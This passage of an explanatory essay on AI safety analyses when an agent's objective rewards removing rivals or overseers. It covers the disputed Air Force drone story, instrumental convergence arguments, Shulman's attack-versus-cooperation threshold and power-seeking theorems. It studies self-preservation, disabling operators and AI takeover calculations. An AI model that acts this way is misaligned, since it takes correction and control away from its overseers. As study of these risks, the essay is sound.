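# When an AI agent's objective rewards removing other agents who constrain it

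## What it means for an objective to reward removing another agent

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, a person or a company. Agents often share a world, and sometimes one would reach its goal more fully if another stopped acting. Researchers in AI safety study these cases because designers usually write an artificial agent's goal as a score, and a score can favour acts that the designers never considered. These can include disabling another agent, locking it out of a system, displacing it or destroying it. *Removal* here means any of these four acts.

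Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The rule that produces this reward is the agent's *objective*, or reward function. Training gradually changes the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, towards whatever brings the largest total reward. A policy can therefore score well even if it earns nothing for a while. An agent that removes another often gives up some reward at first in this way, then works unhindered afterwards.

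So the claim that an objective rewards removal is a comparison between policies. Write J(π) for the total score that an agent can expect if it follows policy π. The objective rewards removing another agent when

max J(π) over policies that remove it > max J(π) over policies that leave it in place.

An objective can reward removing another agent even if the agent pursuing it has no malice and doesn't see the other as an enemy. A particular agent still might not do it, because it may never learn the higher-scoring policy in training or may lack the means to carry it out.

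### How another agent lowers the score

A *constraining agent* is one whose presence lowers the score that another agent can reach. The simplest case is competition, as when two delivery robots need the same charger and one must wait while the other uses it.

Interference is more direct, because the other agent undoes or blocks the first agent's work. If one program deletes old files to free disk space while a backup program keeps restoring them, each makes the other's job harder even though both are working properly.

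Then there is oversight. An *overseer* is a person or system entitled to correct, limit or stop the agent. If the objective counts only finished work, every correction and every veto costs points, including the ones that prevent a disaster. Removing a competitor frees a charger. Removing an overseer also takes away the means of finding out that the objective was wrong, which is why overseers get so much attention in the safety literature. (One party can do all of this at once. A colleague might use the same computer as an AI agent, revert its changes and have the authority to shut it down.)

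### How removal comes to earn points

Sometimes designers reward removal directly. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a test in which learning agents each control one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II. By default, they earn points for damage dealt, plus 10 for each enemy unit killed and 200 for winning. On the map that sets 27 marines against 30, the kill bonuses add up to 300, more than the bonus for victory. The experiments in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) still used those default bonuses. Rewarding removal directly is risky, because a chess program that earned points for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. But anyone who reads the reward function can see that it rewards removal.

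A *zero-sum* score, in which one agent's gain is always another's equal loss, also rewards removing another agent, even if it includes no explicit reward for removal. Suppose two robots work in separate rooms and never meet. Each does one job per step for 100 steps, and its score is the number of jobs it does minus the number the other does. If neither interferes, both score 0. If one can spend its first 5 steps shutting the other down, it finishes with 95 jobs against 5 and scores 90. The other robot never interfered with its work, and constrained its score only by doing its own job well.

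Safety researchers worry most about cases where the task is innocent and removing another agent is only a means to it. A goal that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal is called an *instrumental goal*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must fetch coffee. To succeed, it has to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee arrives, even though nobody wrote resistance into its objective. The broader instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals. *AM-Bench* (2026), a suite of tests for misbehaviour in AI agents, counts five of these, with self-preservation as the standard example.

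Ward and colleagues offer a test for telling a means from a side effect. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He would still burn down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect. But he intends to get the insurance money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway.

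The same test distinguishes removals that are a means from those that are a side effect. Suppose a cleaning robot disables a second robot that keeps tipping dirt on the floor. If the second robot were guaranteed to stop working by itself, the cleaner would have no reason to disable it, so the removal was a means. If the cleaner had instead crushed the second robot while taking the shortest route across the room, it would still take that route with the guarantee in place. The second robot stops working in both cases, but the remedies differ. A designer can fix the shortcut by adding a small penalty for running things over, whereas when removal is a means, the agent's whole objective favours it.

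The test based on observed behaviour matches the one based on the agent's own beliefs only if the agent is what Ward and colleagues call "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it adapts its behaviour well when the world changes. Trained agents often don't adapt this well. An agent that learned to disable its rivals might keep doing so out of habit after they had become harmless, and an experimenter would then wrongly classify the removal as a side effect.

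### A worked example

Suppose again that a robot can do one job per step for 100 steps, and its score is the number of jobs it completes. Another robot nearby keeps undoing things, which reduces the first robot's score by 30. If the first robot does nothing about this, it finishes with 70 jobs. If it can disable the other robot in 5 steps, it has 95 steps left without interference and finishes with 95 jobs. The objective doesn't mention other robots, but it rewards removing this one because doing so raises the score by 25.

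Suppose the annoying neighbour also carries supplies, and that this help is worth 20 jobs. Removing it may also bring a penalty. If there is a one-in-five chance that the owner finds out and imposes a loss worth 50 jobs, the expected penalty is 10 jobs.

| | Leave the other robot in place | Remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Interference only | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 5 = 95 |
| Interference, help and a possible penalty | 100 − 30 + 20 = 90 | 100 − 5 − 10 = 85 |

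Removal now costs 35 (5 for the work of removing, 20 in lost help and 10 in expected penalty) and saves only 30. The robot does better to spare its neighbour. In general, removal pays when

interference > cost of removal + lost help + expected penalty.

Every term here is an amount of the agent's own score, so the other robot's work for its owner doesn't count unless a designer includes it in the objective or the owner can respond in a way that lowers the agent's score.

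The length of the task also matters, because some of these losses grow with time and others don't. Suppose the robot loses 0.3 jobs per step to its neighbour's interference and gains 0.2 per step from its help, while the 5 steps of work and the penalty of 10 count only once. Over 200 steps, the robot loses 60 jobs to interference if it spares its neighbour, and 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 if it removes it. Removal is therefore the better choice over 200 steps, although sparing the neighbour was better over 100, and the break-even point is 150. So an agent's restraint on short tasks is weak evidence that it will show restraint on long ones, even if nothing about the agent changes.

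The inequality only compares removing the other robot with putting up with it. There may be other options, such as moving to another room or agreeing on who does what. If one of those takes little effort, removal can be better than putting up with the robot and still be a poor choice.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of an AI removing its overseer comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. Hamilton described a simulated drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go or no-go. The operator sometimes said no, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", in Hamilton's words as The War Zone reported them in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator…*,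 so it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for that, the drone destroyed the communication tower that relayed the operator's orders.

The story spread worldwide, and the Royal Aeronautical Society soon published a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact could not verify every simulation that the service or its partners might have run, but found no evidence that the incident occurred as first described. It also could not find out where the thought experiment came from.

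Hamilton stood by the point of the story, saying "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. He was partly right, because an argument can establish what a given objective would favour. The inequality above shows that the drone would have to lose more from vetoes than from attacking the operator. A bigger problem for the story is that the drone must also be able to fire without approval, either because silence counts as a yes or because it can override the lock. Otherwise, a dead operator approves nothing, the drone earns no more points, and the "lost help" in the inequality is everything it could have earned. The War Zone raised much the same doubt at the time, and also questioned why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks outright.

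The communication tower is the more instructive part of the drone story. Whether or not anyone ever built the drone, a penalty for killing the operator discourages one way of removing an overseer but leaves the others unpenalized.

We can't learn from an argument alone how a trained system would behave. For a drone to learn by trial and error to attack its operator, someone would have had to build a simulator where missiles could hit the operator, and the drone would have had to hit the operator often enough to learn that this earned points. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga…* (2023), retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that the story could have happened as told. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that reinforcement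 learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they have understood their situation and turned on their controller. More often, he said, they take directions literally or find a flaw in the reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

The drone story and the Tetris example are more alike than Scharre's contrast suggests. Shooting the operator would also exploit a flaw in the reward, and it would not necessarily require more understanding than pausing Tetris. But no one has shown that the drone existed, as the Tetris program did. To count as an observation, the drone story would need a reward function that others could read, a record of training, a count of the runs that ended in an attack, and comparison runs in which the operator never said no. Researchers now have records of real systems,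 including AI agents that ended each other's processes on shared computers.

### Removals that nobody minds

Many removals are what the designer intended. Antivirus software exists to shut down other programs. A chess player who captures the opponent's queen greatly reduces the opponent's ability to win, and the opponent accepts this as part of the game. The inequality doesn't distinguish these cases from the drone's, because removal raises the score in all of them.

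Definitions of sabotage run into the same difficulty. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), a system that builds games to draw out particular behaviours from language models, defines sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective, for example by blocking, destroying or withholding resources. That definition alone would cover most good moves in chess. To tell sabotage from ordinary competent play, Gu and colleagues check that each game's opening briefing states the norms clearly. They also discard scenarios that normal rational play already wins. In the remaining games, a player who sabotages has something to gain from it and violates a norm in the briefing.

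Whether an act is allowed is separate from whether it is useful, so a good experiment varies the two independently. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language model agents, includes a pair of task variants in which the rules always permit the act, but it helps with the task in only one. If agents do it more often when it helps, usefulness is affecting their behaviour, because permission is the same in both variants.

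A designer therefore has to decide which removals an agent should refuse even though its objective rewards them. In easy cases, it is enough to check whether the agent has permission to remove the other agent. Permission is a less helpful test when an antivirus program shuts down a legitimate backup tool because the tool slows its scans, or when an agent with authority to close idle processes closes the one that was monitoring it.

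## Philosophical arguments that most goals favour removing those who interfere

The inequality above compares removal with restraint for one objective in one situation. Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued more broadly that agents with almost any goal have a reason to remove others who interfere with them. If this is true, designers can't avoid the problem by choosing a harmless task, and we can predict that a capable AI will have this reason even if we don't know its goal.

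The claim grew out of work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated this with a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off because it would then win no more games.

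The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form and listed five instrumental goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue: surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

### The argument, premise by premise

Removing other agents isn't on Bostrom's list. It comes up only in the paper's conclusion, where an agent that calculates the decimals of pi has, in many situations, a reason "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". A footnote adds that human beings might be such threats. Getting from the list to that conclusion takes several steps:

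1. Almost any goal is better served if the agent keeps running, has more resources and can work without interference.
2. Other agents can threaten all of these. They can switch the agent off, use resources that it needs, undo its work or rewrite its goal.
3. An agent that can no longer act poses none of these threats.
4. So a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop threatening agents from acting.

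*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies this reasoning to the chess robot. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will form the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". Killing the roboticist would not lower its score, which counts only chess wins.

Whether the robot has reason to remove the roboticist depends on how long the attempts to interfere continue. If it expects a single attempt, it has a reason to block that attempt, perhaps by moving away from the socket. Suppose blocking would lose it one game a day, while disabling the roboticist would lose it 20 games in total. Removal then loses fewer games only if the attempts go on for more than 20 days.

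The argument that most goals favour taking resources is also weaker as an argument for removing the resources' owners. Omohundro wrote that systems will be motivated to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade leaves the other agent in place, and so does most theft. An agent has a reason to remove the owner only if the owner would resist, take the resources back or keep using them up.

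"Almost any goal" also has exceptions. Bostrom's argument for survival assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and an agent whose work ends in a minute gains little from protecting itself beyond that. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If the goal is a numerical score, the obvious answer is that an act promotes it by raising the expected score, but it's less obvious what promotes a goal like "keep the house pleasant".

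### From having a reason to acting on it

The numbered argument concludes that an agent has a reason to act, but agents have many reasons they never act on. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many ends, but that Gallow is still unlikely to try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some have replied that such pursuits would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

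In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help Thorstad achieve many goals. Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if it were possible to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Omohundro's chess robot has no such competing reasons because Omohundro left them out of its score, and the chess example depends on that omission.

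We can predict removal only if the agent can notice the option and carry it out. Its goal must also extend far enough into the future to make removal worth the effort, and its other values must not outweigh the gain. Thorstad describes two ways the last condition could hold. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm it does, or it might value its goal so highly that achievable gains outweigh even a harm it weighs properly.

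Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will be like this, because language models understand instructions much better than the simple programs in most examples of misbehaviour. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is reasonable evidence that a language model can recognise a bad reading of its goal. It's much weaker evidence about what an agent would do after training had rewarded it for results, since a model can recognise what people meant and still not act on it.

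Thorstad is also arguing against the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, which an agent would do only if its reasons not to were very weak. An agent could much more easily end up disabling a backup program that slows down a job, because it might care enough about people never to hurt one and still have no values that count against disabling the program.

Even modest concern for others can be enough to stop an agent from removing them when the harm is large and the gain is small. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, partly because they may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. A Scientific American article, by contrast, moves quickly from a robot that fetches coffee to one with a strong incentive for disabling its off switch "or even exterminating anyone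 who might interfere with its mission". Once the robot has disabled the switch, extermination adds very little to its chance of bringing the coffee and takes much longer than the task itself.

These arguments assume that the agent weighs its options consistently. Omohundro argued that capable systems would become consistent because others can exploit inconsistent ones. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that never expects to meet an exploiter loses little by being somewhat inconsistent. An inconsistent agent could fail to remove a rival despite having a good reason to, or attack one without a good reason.

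### When an AI would rather cooperate

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) considered AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of success. Shulman argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such cases, because a lower chance of winning also makes conflict less attractive compared with cooperation. The AI's choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating, compared with what it expects from a successful attack and from a failed one.

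Write S for the value of a successful attack, F for the value of a failed one, C for the value of cooperating and p for the chance of success. An attack has an expected value of pS + (1 − p)F. If S is greater than F, attacking is better than cooperating when

p > (C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attack 0 and cooperation 60. The AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people make cooperation worth 90, the threshold rises to 90%. Harsher consequences for failure also raise the threshold. If cooperation is worth 60 but a failed attack is worth −100, the AI needs a chance of success above 80%.

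Shulman suggested two ways of reducing the risk if nobody can build reliably safe AI. Designers could build systems whose demands for resources are cheap to satisfy, and people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what such a system gets from cooperating and what it would get from a successful attack. The second proposal depends on trust. If the AI gives a promise worth 90 only a 50% chance of being kept, and expects nothing otherwise, cooperation is worth just 45 to it. (Whether the two sides can make such a bargain hold is a problem for game theory.)

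Goals that take few resources to satisfy are harder to design than they sound. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check the count again and again, as long as nothing better competed for its effort. Each check adds very little value, though. If cooperation already gives the agent 99.9 out of 100, a successful attack gives it 100 and a failed one gives it 0, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 99.9%. This protects well against an agent that has real doubts about winning, but an agent that is certain to win would still attack for the last 0.1 unless something else in its values stopped it.

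The threshold also explains why good behaviour can stop suddenly. Bostrom warned that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would turn on people as soon as it expected to do better by destroying them. This can happen without any change in its goal, once the agent is strong enough.

An agent may have less reason to remove others once it is much stronger than they are. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but would hardly matter to a very powerful one. The commenter estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources and face less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humanity. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then decide whether it killed them. The numbers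 are guesses, but the point is good. The threat from another agent is a strong reason to remove it only when the first agent is strong enough to win but too weak to ignore it. A powerful agent might still take everyone's resources, but that would be a different motive.

The clearest examples in Bostrom's paper concern a superintelligence with no significant rivals. He acknowledged that uncertainty about other powerful agents complicates the picture in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend", and any argument about removing rivals has to address this.

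### What randomly chosen desires predict

Defenders of the argument say that it holds for "most" goals, which requires some way of counting goals. Gallow tries to provide one by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He represents Sia's desires with a function that assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, and draws that function at random. If Sia has n options, an option is convergent in a weak sense when Sia's chance of choosing it is greater than 1 in n.

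Suppose Sia can remove a rival or spare it, and each choice is certain to lead to a particular outcome. If we draw the values of both outcomes in the same way, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The rival's ability to interfere with Sia's plans doesn't make Sia more likely to prefer removal, because we don't know what those plans are, and the rival may be doing exactly what Sia wants. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour each of them.

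Gallow does find that Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose either a certain outcome or one of two coin flips, each of which decides between two other outcomes. If we draw the values of all five outcomes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the certain outcome is the best choice about 38% of the time, rather than the one-third we might expect. A coin flip's expected value is the average of two values, so it tends to be near the middle, while a single outcome is more often very good or very bad. Sia also leans towards keeping its present desires and having more choices later. But Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or resources.

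If random desires don't generally favour survival, they don't generally favour removing someone who threatens it either. The remaining biases can count for or against removal. A world without a rival may be more predictable, but attacking the rival leaves more to chance because the attack can fail. Removing an overseer might give Sia more choices later, but Gallow told readers of a draft that even this has two opposing effects. More plans begin with the option that keeps choices open, but those plans are less predictable. Gallow had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular decision.

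The weak point is how Gallow samples desires. Each outcome gets its value independently, so knowing that Sia loves a world with 1,000 chess wins doesn't help us predict how much she values one with 1,001. Real objectives are rarely like that. A robot that scores a point per win values both worlds almost equally, and a rival who halves its wins lowers its score in nearly every version of the future. Gallow replied to this kind of complaint by asking which distribution critics would use instead. That's a fair question for anyone who makes claims about "most goals", but a designer who has written an objective can work out what that particular objective favours without a distribution.

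### Having power and removing others

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) counts goals differently and partly vindicates Bostrom. Tarsney treats an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. He defines the agent's power as the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over those outcomes, that it can still bring about. He then gives the agent a random goal, without favouring any outcome in advance, and assumes that it maximises its expected score on that goal.

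A random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers every lottery the other offers and some extra ones. The extra lotteries can't make the agent's best option worse, and for some goals they make it better. If they widen the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the position that offers them.

Survival looks like a convergent goal on this account. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, the one over what happens without it. If it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it everything that destruction would and usually more. Tarsney admits that this argument is somewhat idealised. If we treat "destroyed" and "alive but idle" as different outcomes, neither position offers every lottery the other does, and the result no longer applies. Much of the apparent conflict with Gallow depends on how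 finely we divide outcomes.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, an agent in one position can rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In another position, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2 and leave the other three at 1/6 each.

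| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please does better by favouring the one good outcome. Similarly, an agent that mainly needs to avoid disaster might remove a dangerous but useful rival, while one that needs something rare might keep the rival for its help.

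Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost at will. Most goals would then favour seeking that power, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to such power, convergence may be of relatively little use for prediction.

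None of this shows that agents will remove others, and Tarsney leaves that question open. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza without the others losing any. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes partly rivalrous, and Tarsney suggests that seeking it then also means disempowering others to some extent.

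Tarsney's own definition creates a further obstacle. An agent that permanently destroys a rival may gain some options, but it can no longer bring about any outcome in which the rival is still active. Its options after removal therefore don't usually include all the options it had before, so the simple result about extra lotteries can't show that removal is convergent. That result fits the *ability* to remove a rival better than the act. An agent with a reliable switch for its rival can leave it running or turn it off, and loses options only when it does something irreversible.

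### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler challenge another item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. Suppose the chess robot drops its goal at noon. It wins no games that afternoon, but it no longer has the goal of winning, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Southan and colleagues conclude that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

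Bostrom's argument applies at 11:55, when the robot still has the goal of winning games and can foresee that an operator will rewrite that goal at noon. Locking the operator out would lead to more wins, so the robot's current goal favours doing it. The timing problem may show that an agent that abandons its goal has made no mistake. But it does not seem to remove the reason to stop someone else from changing the goal, at least for an agent that scores future outcomes by its present goal.

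Even if the objection fully succeeds, it affects only one motive for removal. The robot could be indifferent to a new goal and still have a reason to disable someone who was about to unplug it, or a competitor who kept taking its chessboard. A willingness to change goals also doesn't always make an agent safer. Omohundro credits Shulman with observing that an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and let others know about it, to deter attacks.

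### What argument alone can establish

The verbal argument is strongest for an agent whose objective we already know. If the objective depends on future outcomes and another agent will keep lowering the score, the first agent has a reason to stop the second, though removal may not be the easiest way and other things the first agent values may weigh against it. This is reason enough to check an objective before training a system on it.

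Whether most goals favour removal depends on how we count goals and outcomes, and reasonable methods give different answers. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to make the counting exact with power-seeking theorems, in which they fix the possible situations and then count how many reward functions favour each choice.

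## Theorems and small computed worlds

The power-seeking theorems use a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns each state a number. A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), sets how much future rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value if γ is 0.9 and about 90% if γ is 0.99, so an agent with a high γ is far-sighted. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total.

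In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) held the states and actions fixed and asked which actions would be optimal under most possible reward functions.

### Counting end states

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single room, and the right path leads to a hall where the robot can choose among three more rooms. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned to the four rooms at random. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements and on the right in the other 18. A far-sighted robot's total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up, so going right is best three times in four.

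Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as the average score that it could reach from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from state s when its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that can move in one step to any of k states that it can never leave has power k/(k + 1), the average of the highest of k draws. The robot therefore has power 1/2 in the left-hand room and 3/4 in the hall.

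The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left the better choice, exchanging the left room's reward with that of one particular room on the right makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so left is never better for a majority of the rearrangements. The same proof works in larger worlds if the options behind one move include a copy of the options behind the other, with some states relabelled.

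Shutdown is rarely the best outcome in this count because models usually represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of 999 other states, shutdown would be best in only one out of 1,000 random assignments of rewards.

### From shutdown to removal

Another agent can change the count by closing rooms. Suppose a running guard robot keeps our robot out of every room but the first. If our robot disables the guard, it can settle in any of three rooms, including the first. That makes four possible end states, one with the guard running and three with it off. If rewards are assigned to these end states at random, disabling the guard is the better choice three times in four. Disabling it also raises our robot's power from 1/2 to 3/4.

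Under Tarsney's definition of power, an agent that destroys a rival gives up every outcome that includes the rival. The swapping proof avoids this difficulty because it only requires the robot's new outcomes to include a relabelled copy of its old ones, not the old outcomes themselves.

The same counting applies to an agent that helps. If the guard opened three rooms while it ran and only one room stayed open without it, leaving it alone would be better in three deals out of four. Removing another agent raises power when that agent closes off more than it opens up.

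Disabling the guard still closes off one of the four end states, so the robot may have reason to wait. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot in a room with a vase. Under most objectives, that robot does better not to break the vase immediately, because it would lose options. But in the guard example, three of the four end states have the guard switched off, so a far-sighted robot will probably disable it eventually, although the theorem about end states doesn't establish when.

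It also ignores how long the agent takes to disable the guard. In its strictest form, it assumes the agent maximizes only its average reward over an endless future, so taking 5 steps is no better than taking 5,000.

The guard example is an application of the theorem. Turner and colleagues proved nothing specifically about other agents. They conjectured that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

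### What the count takes for granted

A move that gives an agent more power can still be the worse choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north keeps three final destinations open and going northeast keeps only two of them. North offers more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but northeast is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions because it reaches the two shared destinations sooner. Disabling a guard can be a similar detour if the robot only needs the room that is already open, because the extra rooms are then worth nothing to it.

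A Markov decision process also has only one decision-maker, so the guard, like the weather, can appear only as part of the rule that produces the next state. That rule could make the guard hit back when the robot touches it, but the guard can't work out what the robot is planning, offer it a deal or learn from an earlier attack. The theorems also assume a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent.

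Thorstad objects that randomly rearranging an agent's rewards reveals little about how that agent will behave. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of those numbers would make it do otherwise. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. So the theorem is most useful as a warning about objectives that nobody has checked.

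Thorstad's other objection is more damaging. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is an easy solution to shutdown resistance, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

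The second answer seems right, and it affects the guard example too. Suppose the robot can also choose which of five spots the running guard stands on. Five end states now have the guard running and three have it off, so randomly assigned rewards favour sparing it five times in eight. But a robot that scores points for finished jobs gets the same score wherever the guard stands, so it has the same reasons as before to disable the guard. Counting outcomes is informative only if the objective distinguishes between them.

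### Agents that aren't optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. They considered any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as the rewards used in training. A procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the settings that make it choose the first set makes it choose the second. If n different rearrangements do this and produce no settings in common, at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first.

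In the Pac-Man example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best, so n is 2. With the guard, n is 3. The number n measures how strong the tendency is, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only that the larger set would contain the best outcome in at least as many cases as the smaller one.

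The result covers agents that maximise reward, agents that pick an outcome at random, and a simple learner that tries each action and keeps the one that seemed best. It excludes a program that does the same thing whatever its settings.

It also excludes agents that are too weak to reach the other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players collect treasure across many rooms. DQN, an early deep learning system for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so it stays there however keys and swords are rewarded. A better explorer could go after a sword several rooms away if swords were worth more than keys. Similarly, a robot that never discovers how to disable a guard will leave the guard alone under every reward function. Its behavior is weak evidence of what a more capable robot trained on the same rewards would do.

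The theorem supports the worry about removal only for agents whose choices depend on where those choices lead. Suppose that only one of the five available actions keeps the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* alive at the start. If an agent chooses by rewards attached to actions, four times as many settings lead it to a fatal action as to the safe one. An agent that chooses by final outcomes will usually survive, because more outcomes are reachable after the first few seconds. Similarly, if only one of five actions disables a guard, an agent that chooses by action rewards will usually do something else, even if removing the guard would make hundreds of outcomes reachable. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that choose by action rewards less worrying, but also less useful.

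This work still gives every rearrangement of the settings equal weight, and it does not include a second agent that makes its own plans. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that training an agent on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward in new situations. They expect different rewards to instil different goals, which would make trained agents retargetable too, but they call this speculation.

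### A universe divided into regions

An agent might also interfere with others because they have something it can use. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this with a universe divided into regions. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and the resources it has allocated to a region determine what it can do there. Its total score is the sum of the scores for each region's final state. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if the region's state never affects the total, even though people may live there and care a great deal about what happens to it.

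Suppose gathering resources from the region eventually yields at least as much as it uses, as solar panels eventually produce the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an indifferent agent can reach a higher score with the region's resources than it can elsewhere without gathering any of them, every optimal strategy for that agent gathers resources from the region.

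An agent that cares a little does the same. If the best and worst states of the region differ by at most Δ in its score, every optimal strategy gathers resources there when

v > u + Δ.

The proof is that an agent that leaves the region's resources alone gains at most Δ in the region's own score and gives up v − u elsewhere. If u is 100 and v is 130, the agent's concern for the region can't protect it when Δ is less than 30.

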